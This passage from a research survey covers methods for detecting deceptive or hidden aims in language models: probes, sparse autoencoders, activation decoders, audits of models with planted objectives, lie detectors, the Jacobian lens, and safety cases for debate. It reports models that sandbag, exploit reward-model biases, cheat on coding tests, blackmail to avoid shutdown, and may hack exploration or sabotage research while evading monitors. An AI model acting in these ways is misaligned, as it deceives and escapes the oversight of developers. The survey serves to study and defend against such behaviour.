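Cooney and colleagues also developed a variant, the Did-You-Lie probe. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activations at its "yes" or "no". The training examples include models that answered honestly, models that lied and then confessed, and models that lied and then denied it. An honest model and one that denies its lie both reply "no", so the probe has to tell them apart by something other than the reply.

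Probes are cheap, but each one detects only the property that researchers chose in advance.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and no guess about what to look for. It breaks each activation into a small number of reusable features, which might stand for "criticism of government" or "computer code". The usual procedure is:

1. Collect the model's activations on a large amount of text.
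2. Train an encoder that turns each set of activations h into a long list of feature strengths f, and a decoder that turns the list back into an approximation, ĥ.
3. Reward accurate reconstruction with few active features. A common loss is |h − ĥ|² + λ · (the sum of the strengths in f), where λ sets how heavily to penalize active features.
4. Work out what each feature stands for by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. Another model can do this automatically.
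5. Run the autoencoder on the model under investigation and see which features are active.

#### Activation decoders

An activation decoder is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The best-known kind is the activation oracle, which learns to answer questions about them:

1. Run the target model on texts about which researchers can already answer certain questions.
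2. Give the decoder the resulting activations together with one of those questions.
3. Train the decoder to produce the known answer.
4. Give it activations from a new text and ask what they represent.

Decoders can express relationships between ideas, which a list of features cannot. However, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) warns that decoders need far more resources than simpler tools and may produce descriptions that the activations do not support.

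### Searching a model for a planted aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave teams of investigators a model trained to have a hidden objective. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues later reused the model in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (2025), which describes its training. Claude Haiku 3.5 first learned from invented documents about 52 biases in the reward models used for RLHF, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It then practised exploiting 47 of them and learned to conceal this. Tests on unfamiliar cases suggested that it had acquired a general tendency to do what reward models rate highly.

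Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective. The teams had different kinds of access to the model, but four teams are too few to show how much internal access helped. In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, investigators without internal access failed to identify models that were sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

People who have learned the answer cannot play again, so such games are hard to repeat. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

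- *Demonstrations.* The model trained on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour.
- *Synthetic documents.* The model trained on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour.

They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method showed the models examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalized examples of confessions. The combinations produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

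The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator examined each target 16 times with each tool. The table gives the average success rates for ordinary chat and for four tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
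|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's outputs. Interpretability helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned from synthetic documents and had the milder training against confession. The five interpretability tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from demonstrations and had the same milder training. They lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

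The agent caused part of the problem by using the evidence badly. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Steering towards honesty did harm because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

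An SAE helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in one of the easiest models. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the SAE, and 14 with activation oracles. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that had no access to the model's internals.

These results may understate how much interpretability could help a better investigator. They may also overstate it, since training on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces inside a model than an aim that emerges gradually. Models trained not to confess rarely did so when asked directly, but they often revealed the behaviour in ordinary conversation. Well-chosen prompts were more useful than any of the tools that used the model's internals.

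### Asking the model whether it lied

Wang and colleagues used five dishonest models or situations to compare methods for detecting lies and for making models more honest. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to intend harm. In another, they trained the model to obey instructions written in a cipher and to deny knowing what the instructions meant.

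The methods could use labelled examples from unrelated subjects, but none from the situation under test. This restriction makes the task a version of the problem that all three research programmes share. The most successful method trained the model on honest responses to prompts that encouraged deception. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and prompts asking for honesty raised it further, to 65%.

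Asking the model whether a transcript of its own answer contained falsehoods detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82. Asking the same question after the honesty training gave 0.88, the best result. Probes for truth did worse than these simpler methods.

Honesty training is a form of generalization-based elicitation, so elicitation beat reading activations here at what should be one of interpretability's best uses. The weakest results came from the model with the hidden objective, where honesty training produced 36% honest answers and prompting produced 10%. Wang and colleagues are unsure how well that model understands its own goal, so nobody knows how high those figures could go.

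*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Chinese models that censor certain subjects. These models are useful for testing because researchers did not train them to be dishonest for an experiment. Asking a censored model to classify its own answer was a strong baseline, and probes were an effective alternative that ran faster and used less compute.

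Training a model to detect lies has been less successful. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from 12 situations in which open models misreport facts, deny abilities or give false reasons for their answers. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. On the kinds of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds, it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking without fine-tuning.

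How well the detectors worked on new lies depended on how similar those lies looked to the ones they were trained on. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures with text characters also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that their detectors had learned what each situation looked like instead of a general sign of deception.

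Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 without such training when asked about its own lies. Some of the situations were easy because the prompt told the model to lie, but the result suggests that questioning works better as models become more capable. The failures of the detectors in this study show how easily a detector can learn the wrong feature from known lies, but they are not direct evidence against probes because these detectors learned from text.

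### Probes on lies that models have learned

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested whether probes have the same weakness. They instructed 31 open models to lie about facts the models knew. They then fine-tuned two Qwen models to conceal seven kinds of secret, which produced 13 working models. The secrets included a belief that the user is a woman and a habit of failing maths questions asked in English.

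They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector that catches 31% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.31 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.65. The table compares the two probes with an older method, which detects lies from a pattern in the model's probabilities of answering "yes" to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after the suspected lie. All figures are medians.

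| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three methods did much worse on the trained lies. The two probes have the same AUROC there, so the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage seems to come mostly from a threshold that transfers better. Both probes still rank a lie above an honest answer about three-quarters of the time. A developer would need some way to reset the threshold without knowing which answers are lies.

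Cooney and colleagues also instructed a model, without any fine-tuning, to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The Did-You-Lie probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its later failure. The other two methods were close to chance even without fine-tuning, which suggests that they cannot detect this kind of lie at all.

A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the comparison included only models whose reasoning revealed the secret, which favours the judge. Real models may not write down their secrets so clearly.

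Cooney and colleagues also corrected the best-known result for deception probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers, but their published code set the threshold incorrectly. The corrected detection rate is 73.2%. If a developer used the probe to check 100,000 answers, 100 of them lies, it would catch about 73 lies, miss 27 and flag about 1,000 honest answers. Only about one in 15 flagged answers would be a lie, so each would need a second check.

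Probes do improve with scale on instructed lies. Across the 31 models, all four detectors, including the judge, were more accurate on more capable models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) likewise found that probes worked surprisingly well on larger models and failed on smaller ones. Nobody has shown whether the trend holds for lies that come from training. The probes may also be too simple. On GLM 5.1, one of the more capable models, the best detector that did not read the model's reasoning reached only 0.91, even with heavy tuning and instructed lies.

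### Setbacks for sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found that SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from the training examples. The probes also needed little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority and judged the technique by its use in practical tasks.

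Other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAEs sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

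The clearest advantage of SAEs is that they might reveal something nobody thought to look for. A developer who already knows what to look for can train a probe instead, so audits are a fairer test of SAEs than classification is. But in the auditing experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. These results count against SAEs in their current form and have less bearing on probes and decoders.

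### Words that a model is ready to say

The most striking new evidence for interpretability in 2026 came from Anthropic in July. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. It works as follows:

1. Take the activations at one layer and calculate how a small change in them would affect the final layer, at that point in the text and at all later points. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix.
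2. Average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 varied texts. The average, J, keeps what the activations generally dispose the model to say and removes effects specific to one text.
3. Multiply new activations h by J, which estimates their effect on the final layer.
4. Apply W, the model's own table for converting final-layer activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

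In symbols, lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h)), where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The method needs no labels, and once researchers have calculated J, using the method takes little compute.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) found that these word-like representations also take part in the model's silent reasoning. Without them, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. The paper compares this to the difference between thoughts people can describe and automatic processes such as adjusting their posture.

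#### A test that the model recognized

In one experiment's scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and part of the word "blackmail". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognized the scenario as artificial.

The researchers then removed the directions for about 30 such words from the model's activations. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The words in the lens therefore corresponded to something that affected the model's behaviour. In the other 167 runs the model did not attempt blackmail, usually for ethical reasons, so its good behaviour did not depend only on recognizing the test.

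#### Traces of planted aims

Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model from the audit by Marks and colleagues. The words "reward" and "bias" ranked near the top of the lens's output at the start of the model's answers, even to questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a similar model without the hidden objective.

In another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, they counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" on 40 ordinary coding requests. The words appeared often in the cheating model and almost never in a normal one, although nothing in the requests called for deceit. Safety training reduced the signal without removing it, and there was no signal on requests unrelated to coding.

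Both models had learned from synthetic documents, the kind of training that Sheshadri and colleagues found easiest to audit. In the cheating model, the suspicious words were already common after it had trained on the documents, before it had practised cheating on programming tasks. Some of the signal may therefore reflect the documents' subject rather than an aim the model had learned. The researchers also knew which words to count. An investigator with an unfamiliar model would have to decide which of many words were suspicious, and these experiments do not show how often that judgement would raise false alarms.

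The paper does not claim that the lens would reveal all scheming. A dishonest behaviour that a model has practised until it is automatic might bypass the representations the lens reads. The lens also identifies only concepts that fit in a single token and does not show how they relate, so "fake" could describe the situation or the model's own plan. Some of the lens's output makes no sense to people.

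#### From reading to training

The same study used the lens to help explain why a training method that resembles elicitation carried over to behaviour it didn't directly train. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to give answers based on ethical principles, but did not train its behaviour on the tasks themselves. Afterwards, the model was more honest about software bugs that an agent had fabricated, and its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "honestly" and "ethical" had become more common in the lens, and removing their directions raised the score again to 0.22.

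### The shortage of confirmed lies

The main objection to all this work is that a detector trained or tested on known lies may miss the lies that matter. The results for trained lies support this objection, but they also raise a more basic question about what the detectors missed.

A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim or learned to repeat the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of deliberately dishonest open models and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. When a lie detector fails to flag such a model, there may be no lie to detect, and when it does flag one, it may be picking up something other than lying.

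Labels are also uncertain when models lie without having been trained to. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their examples, about a quarter of the labels changed. A model playing a company's spokesperson may deny a product recall without treating the denial as false, because the role has changed what it takes to be true.

Cooney and colleagues tried to solve this by looking for effects of the hidden belief. They asked the model that supposedly thought its user was a woman to translate sentences into French, in which some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. They ran similar tests on a version that supposedly thought its user was a man. On unfamiliar tasks like these, the versions based on the newer Qwen model acted on the expected gender 78% of the time, and those based on the older one did so 60% of the time. The model that secretly failed maths questions referred to its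 plan in 94% of unfamiliar problems.

This is better evidence than a false statement alone, but researchers can confirm that a model is lying only if they have some way to detect its real belief. Their test sets can therefore contain only lies that at least one existing method can find, and they exclude any model that hides its beliefs from every method. Cooney and colleagues also did not train any of their models to defeat the detectors, which would be a harder test.

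They distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The *strong hope* is that a detector can support confident claims, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They consider this far out of reach for current methods. The *weak hope* is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit, even if it picks up general misbehaviour instead of lying. They find this more plausible.

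The weak hope depends on whether different methods miss the same models. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30 of 100 dishonest models and a probe misses 60. If the errors are independent, only 18 models go undetected (30% of 60). If the probe catches only models that the behavioural tests also catch, 30 still go undetected and the probe adds nothing. Combining methods also increases false alarms. If each method wrongly flags 5% of honest models, again independently, together they flag nearly 10%.

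A tool with a lower success rate can still complement a better one. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, transcripts from an automated tester called Petri gave a lower overall success rate than chat alone, but they helped the agent find one behaviour, excessive deference to users, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. However, Petri does not use the model's internals, and there is less evidence that interpretability finds things other methods miss. For the bias against AI regulation, prompting tools worked as well as activation oracles.

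The best argument for independence comes from tests that a model can recognize, because more tests of the same kind would have the same weakness. Gurnee and colleagues showed that changing the model's activations can bring out a hidden tendency in such tests. But in 71% of the unmodified runs, the model wrote that it was being tested, so a person reading its reasoning would have had the same warning.

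## How would a failure be noticed?

In nearly every experiment described so far, researchers had the correct answers. They withheld them from the model and its supervisor, then used them to check whether the method had worked. In real use, developers would not have these answers. If a developer asks whether a million lines of code are safe, a model that has learned the wrong behavior from its training can give an answer that looks as good as a correct one.

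Canavan and colleagues warn that unsupervised elicitation can fail in ways that no test would reveal unless the developer had the true answers. The method is most useful where those answers are missing, so the risk is greatest where developers would most want to use it. Their example is a developer who relies on elicitation to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. An inadequate method might report nothing unusual until it failed catastrophically. They extend the warning to methods that do well on the paper's harder datasets, because a real task may contain a difficulty that nobody foresaw.

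Investigating a random sample of cases may not help much if failures are rare. If one action in 1,000 is illegal, a method that calls every action legal is right 99.9% of the time. A perfect investigation of 200 random actions would have about an 82% chance of finding nothing illegal, in which case the method would seem flawless.

### Two models with the same score

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond while its owners watch through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show, so its predictions must account for any tampering with the camera. The owners train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using situations simple enough for people to understand fully. This training could produce either a "direct translator", which reports what the system has inferred about the room, or a "human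 simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the video. If people label the training cases correctly, the two models score the same.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in a model that checks code. Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty without error. An honest model and a model that predicts the engineer's verdict both score 100%. The developer then gives both models 1,000 harder programs, 100 of which have flaws too subtle for the engineer to see. If the honest model is perfectly accurate, it reports those 100 programs as faulty, while the other model approves them. If the engineer reviews the results, the honest model will appear to have raised 100 false alarms.

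Mistakes in the training labels lower the honest model's score but not the simulator's. If the engineer mislabels 20 of the first 1,000 programs, the simulator still matches every label, while the honest model matches only 98% of them. A developer who chooses the model with the better score will keep the simulator.

Friedl and colleagues prove general versions of both points. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally in all circumstances will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, no training strategy that depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest model.

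The theorem rules out a guarantee that elicitation will work, but it does not show that elicitation will usually fail. It covers strategies that favor neither of two models when both perform equally well. The hope behind elicitation is that real training favors truthful reporting, because the model already represents the truth and can report it more easily than it can simulate a person. This may be right, but the training scores cannot confirm it.

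The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers another way to favour the honest model, which is to reward answers that are hard to predict or that respond strongly to changes in what the system has worked out. A simulator could still earn the reward by using the system's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible, and then describing it. Its answers would vary with the internal state but would be no more informative.

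*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under several levels of oversight, so that in use it can answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. Training would give the model examples of how verdicts change as oversight improves, but developers still could not check whether it generalizes correctly from the best oversight they can provide to an ideal evaluator.

### The leap of faith

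In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike, who co-wrote the first weak-to-strong paper, discusses the moment when checking stops. Developers may have plenty of evidence from other settings and may be able to check a few answers at very high cost. Beyond that, he writes, they are taking a "leap of faith on generalization". He expects superhuman models to recognize when this happens, which makes it a natural point for them to turn on their developers.

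This objection is about scheming, which Canavan and colleagues did not test. A cooperative model that has learned the wrong lesson makes mistakes wherever that lesson differs from the truth, and a wider range of test questions may reveal some of those mistakes. A scheming model could lie only when nobody can check its answers, so more tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident without making the model safer.

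Leike dislikes the leap but still sees uses for weak-to-strong training. It could reduce the number of human labels that scalable oversight needs, or provide a second opinion on a model trained another way. If the two models disagree, that may reveal a problem.

### Delayed answers and disagreeing methods

A developer can check the answers to some hard questions later, for example by asking a model in March which of two training methods will work better and running the experiment in June. This can separate an honest model from a human simulator, but only on questions that people would have answered wrongly in March. If people would have answered 180 of 200 questions correctly, the simulator would score 90%, and an honest model that knew those 180 answers and half of the other 20 would score 95%.

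Answers also arrive late more often for some subjects than for others. An experiment will show which training method works better, but developers may not learn that a model has a hidden aim until the model acts on it. UK AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) raises a similar concern about sandwiching in its Alignment Team's 2025 research agenda: tasks that people can easily oversee may be unusually well suited to alignment methods, so success on them could hide failures elsewhere.

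Comparing methods gives a quicker warning. If an easy-to-hard probe and an unsupervised method disagree on a question, at least one is wrong, and the developer knows to investigate that question. Agreement is less informative because the methods may share a mistake. When Canavan and colleagues tested methods on public figures' statements, nearly every method followed political leaning, so a majority vote probably would have too.

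### Planted errors and one-sided debates

A developer can test a debate system by planting known errors in correct solutions and counting how many the judge catches after hearing the critic. The result may apply only to the kinds of error planted. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) illustrates this with a different task, in which AI agents extract information from datasheets. An agent can report the right value after a faulty process, so the researchers planted 50 such failures by withholding tools for navigation or cross-checking. A test of the final values caught none of them, while a detector that examined the process caught all 50. But the detector's rules check for exactly the tools that the researchers withheld, and the paper limits its claim to such faults.

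Planted errors may also be easier to catch than a trained debater's errors. Training rewards the debater for convincing the judge, so the errors that remain are likely to be ones the judge misses.

An evaluator can spot other warning signs without knowing which answers are wrong. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won on almost every problem. This was suspicious because it was unlikely that almost every solution was wrong.

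They also tested whether training had stabilized. Both debaters may still be changing their strategies even when the win rate is steady, so the researchers matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40% of training, neither was clearly improving, and accuracy levelled off at about the same point. Even if this check shows that the contest is stable, false arguments may still be rewarded.

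A more familiar check would have been misleading. Developers often compare a model's reward on training problems with its reward on new ones, because a large gap suggests that the model has fit the training problems too closely. In this experiment, the gap was much larger with true rewards than with the judge's verdicts. It was small even with plain AI feedback, where the model learned to exploit the judge. A trick that fools the judge can work just as well on new problems, so a small gap does not rule out reward hacking.

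The judge's confidence may also help reveal a failure. Carro and colleagues found that people's verdicts after a debate were more reliable when the people were highly confident. But those debaters were untrained, and a debater that had learned to persuade people might also make them confident in wrong answers.

### Planted aims and false alarms

UK AISI describes a more demanding version of the audits with planted aims, meant to test alignment methods in general. One team chooses data and training methods to give a model bad aims, within a compute limit. Another team then applies its alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and the researchers measure how much bad behaviour remains. The first team can plant only aims that it can think of and knows how to train. In earlier audits, the training method also affected how easily investigators could detect an aim.

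A detector's false-alarm rate is easier to measure, because developers can collect answers they know are honest. But a low false-alarm rate does not show how many lies the detector misses. The table gives the expected number of flags among 100,000 answers if a detector flags 1% of honest ones.

| Lies among the answers | Share of lies caught | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 73% | 1,720 |
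| 1,000 | 5% | 1,040 |

The 73% is the corrected detection rate from the original tests of the deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The 5% follows from the probe's median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on trained lies, assuming it still flags 1% of honest answers. Chance alone typically changes the number of flags by about 30, so a developer could hardly tell the 1,040 flags expected with a thousand lies from the 1,000 expected with none.

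### Many consistency checks

Leike's response to the weakness of any one check is to use many. He describes alignment techniques as ways of testing whether a model's claims are consistent with other evidence:

- Its answer to a whole task should match its answers to the separate parts.
- Its behaviour should be consistent with its own explanations and criticisms.
- It should give the same answer when asked in different ways, especially if it cannot pass information between the conversations.
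- Its claims should agree with those of copies that weak-to-strong training has produced from human labels.
- Its claims should fit what researchers know about its internal workings.

He adds checks against the rules of logic and probability, and against the model's own interpretation of its general instructions. A model that passes every check is either truthful or an "incredibly consistent liar". Each new check makes it harder to lie consistently, and the aim is to make it too hard for even the best models.

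The benefit of using several checks depends on whether they miss different false claims. Suppose each check catches 60% of false claims. If five checks are independent, about 1% of false claims (0.4⁵) pass all of them. If all five rely on the same cue, they miss the same 40%. The middle row of the table shows a mixed case, in which each check still catches 60% of all false claims, but 10% escape every check and the checks are independent on the rest.

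| Relation between the checks | Missed by five checks | Missed by ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10% of false claims escape every check | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| All rely on the same cue | 40% | 40% |

In the mixed case, doubling the number of checks achieves almost nothing. Adding one check that catches some of the claims all the others miss would help more. More checks also produce more false alarms. Five independent checks that each wrongly flag 5% of true claims would together flag about 23% of them.

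Several of Leike's checks probably share a weakness, which is that a human simulator could pass them. It answers from a person's picture of the world, which can be coherent and still wrong, so its answers could be consistent with each other, follow the rules of logic and stay the same when a question is reworded. Copies trained on labels from the same people could learn the same mistakes and so agree with each other. Interpretability is the most promising source of an independent check, because a model's activations may contain information that the human labels lack. Researchers can measure how much the checks overlap on planted lies, but the overlap may differ for lies that nobody planted.

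### The safety case for debate

A safety case is a developer's argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a certain way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers would need to show if they relied on debate training. Its example is an AI agent that does research for an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

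The developers would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game well.
2. A model that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small after the developers start using the model.
4. The remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

#### Whether training has found the best strategies

The main threat to the first claim is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. For example, it might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. Its reward would then level off as if the model had nothing more to learn.

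Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater further while keeping its opponent fixed. If the opponent's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. Kenton and colleagues similarly compare earlier and later versions, but all the versions came from the same training run and might avoid the same strategies. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee against exploration hacking, and they expect this to require new methods that examine a model's internals.

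#### Whether winning means being right

The second claim compares the real debate with an imaginary one in which every argument and counterargument is explored and a human judges each final point. Developers would have to show that the real debate gives nearly the same answers as the imaginary one, and that the imaginary one is mostly right. Obfuscated arguments could make the two debates' answers differ, and systematic human errors could make the imaginary debate's answers wrong.

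Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements of their safety case to meet. Developers can compare people's verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to subjects without known answers. The safety case also assumes that random errors will cancel out during training, so that only systematic errors matter.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a few wrong verdicts from a judge can lead to many more mistakes in learning. In its model, the debaters do not know the judge's standards and have to learn them from the verdicts, without ever seeing the true answers. For some problems, the best method makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to d × k if the judge can be wrong in k rounds. If d is 10 and k is 20, the product is 200, although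 the theorem leaves out a constant factor. By contrast, in ordinary learning from revealed labels, the number of mistakes can stay close to the number of wrong labels when training is long.

The result is for a worst case, with specially constructed problems and errors that can fall anywhere, so it does not refute the assumption about random errors. But it means a judge's low error rate is not enough to show that the trained model will have one too.

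#### Errors after deployment

Buhl and colleagues would keep the error rate low in use by running debates on every answer and action and retraining the model regularly. They cautiously treat each remaining error as if it had the worst possible effect. The developers then have to show that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can get away with in one run.

Suppose a run has 500 actions, 1% of them bad, and sabotage takes 20 bad actions in one run. An average run contains only five. But 20 runs contain 100 on average, and an agent that saved them all for one run could succeed without changing the overall rate. UK AISI points out that standard theory treats errors as random, while an advanced model might control where they occur. The resets are meant to prevent coordination between runs, though Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of the same system might coordinate without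 communicating.

They would also hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed every time. Repeated debates before the same judge are not independent, so this would offer little protection against an error the judge consistently misses.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Some of its steps have no evidence yet. The sketch is still useful because it identifies specific gaps that researchers can work on separately.

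### Could elicitation have a similar case?

No equally detailed safety case for generalization-based elicitation appears to exist. It would be easy to show that a model had learned to fit its labels, but much harder to show that it was honest as well. Debate's argument for honesty is that a liar should lose if the assumptions hold. Elicitation has no matching argument, because an honest model and a human simulator can fit the labels equally well.

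Developers would need evidence that training favours the honest model. Experiments with known answers could provide some, especially if they included the kinds of human error expected in real use. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback during training, so that developers wouldn't have to rely on behaviour alone.

It would also be difficult to keep the model honest in use. Debate produces a new verdict on each answer, which developers can use for retraining. With elicitation alone, they could add more weak labels or easy questions, but the original uncertainty would remain. They also could not calculate how many bad actions to expect, because they would have no reliable error rate for the hard questions. A credible case would probably have to combine elicitation with debate or interpretability.

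### How far the problem affects all three

Debate and interpretability also lack known answers to check their results against. Buhl and colleagues rely on an imaginary, exhaustive debate because nobody can check the model's real answers directly. Kenton and colleagues consider the most critical open question to be whether debate's benefits will carry over to subjects without verifiable answers. Interpretability researchers have few of the confirmed lies they need to test their detectors.

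A failure is hardest to notice with elicitation, because a wrong answer may come with nothing else to examine. A debate leaves a transcript, and a reader can recognize an invented quotation in it without knowing the answer to the question. The output of a probe or decoder can contradict what the model wrote, although researchers still need to know how far to trust that output.

Debate keeps this advantage only while the judge can check the point that decides the argument. If the judge is consistently wrong about such points, a failure of debate can be as hard to notice as a failure of elicitation, because the debates may still look orderly and the win rates may be stable.

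## In which conditions does each approach pay off?

How much a hidden failure matters depends on how likely AI systems are to go wrong. Nobody knows how likely that is for systems more capable than people, so researchers have described a range of scenarios, from alignment being easy to it being impossible. An approach that is enough if alignment is easy may be useless if it is hard.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how difficult alignment could be. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, a catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so developers must not build it. Research on alignment methods has the most effect in the intermediate scenario. At the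 easier end of that scenario, developers can make good progress by refining current training methods, while at the harder end, interpretability seems the most promising approach.

Anthropic also warns that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so good behaviour by current models is consistent with both. Anthropic therefore wants better ways to measure safety as well as to produce it. In a pessimistic world, the measurements could provide evidence to persuade others to stop developing dangerous AI.

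### A ten-level scale

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns a similar idea, from Anthropic's Chris Olah, into a more detailed scale. Each level states what it would take to align AI that is powerful enough to transform society:

- *Levels 1 to 3.* Ordinary training is enough. Level 1 needs almost no special effort, level 2 needs RLHF, and level 3 adds feedback from AI systems.
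- *Levels 4 and 5.* Developers need scalable oversight. At level 5, they also need AI systems to help with research on it.
- *Level 6.* The overseers also need interpretability, for example to detect and penalize internal signs of deception.
- *Level 7.* Models defeat all these methods, but developers can still contain them and learn from experiments on them.
- *Levels 8 to 10.* Developers need a theory of how models generalize before they build the system, or a replacement for deep learning, or there is no solution.

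Martin ranks the techniques by the problems they would solve if they worked. He places interpretability above scalable oversight, but accepts that it may be easier to develop. He sees large jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. In 2023 he placed the methods then in use between levels 2 and 3, and noted that a more capable model might need a higher level than its predecessor.

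Martin published his scale before Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training, so the scale doesn't include it. Where it would fit depends on his assumption, from level 4 upwards, that a strategically aware model with perfect ratings from people has probably learned to simulate their judgement. Generalization-based elicitation tries to avoid this outcome without stronger judges. If it works, some problems that seem to need level 4 or 5 methods would need only a better way of training on weak labels. If it fails, it could worsen the problem by making the model seem better aligned than it is.

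### The worst-case standard

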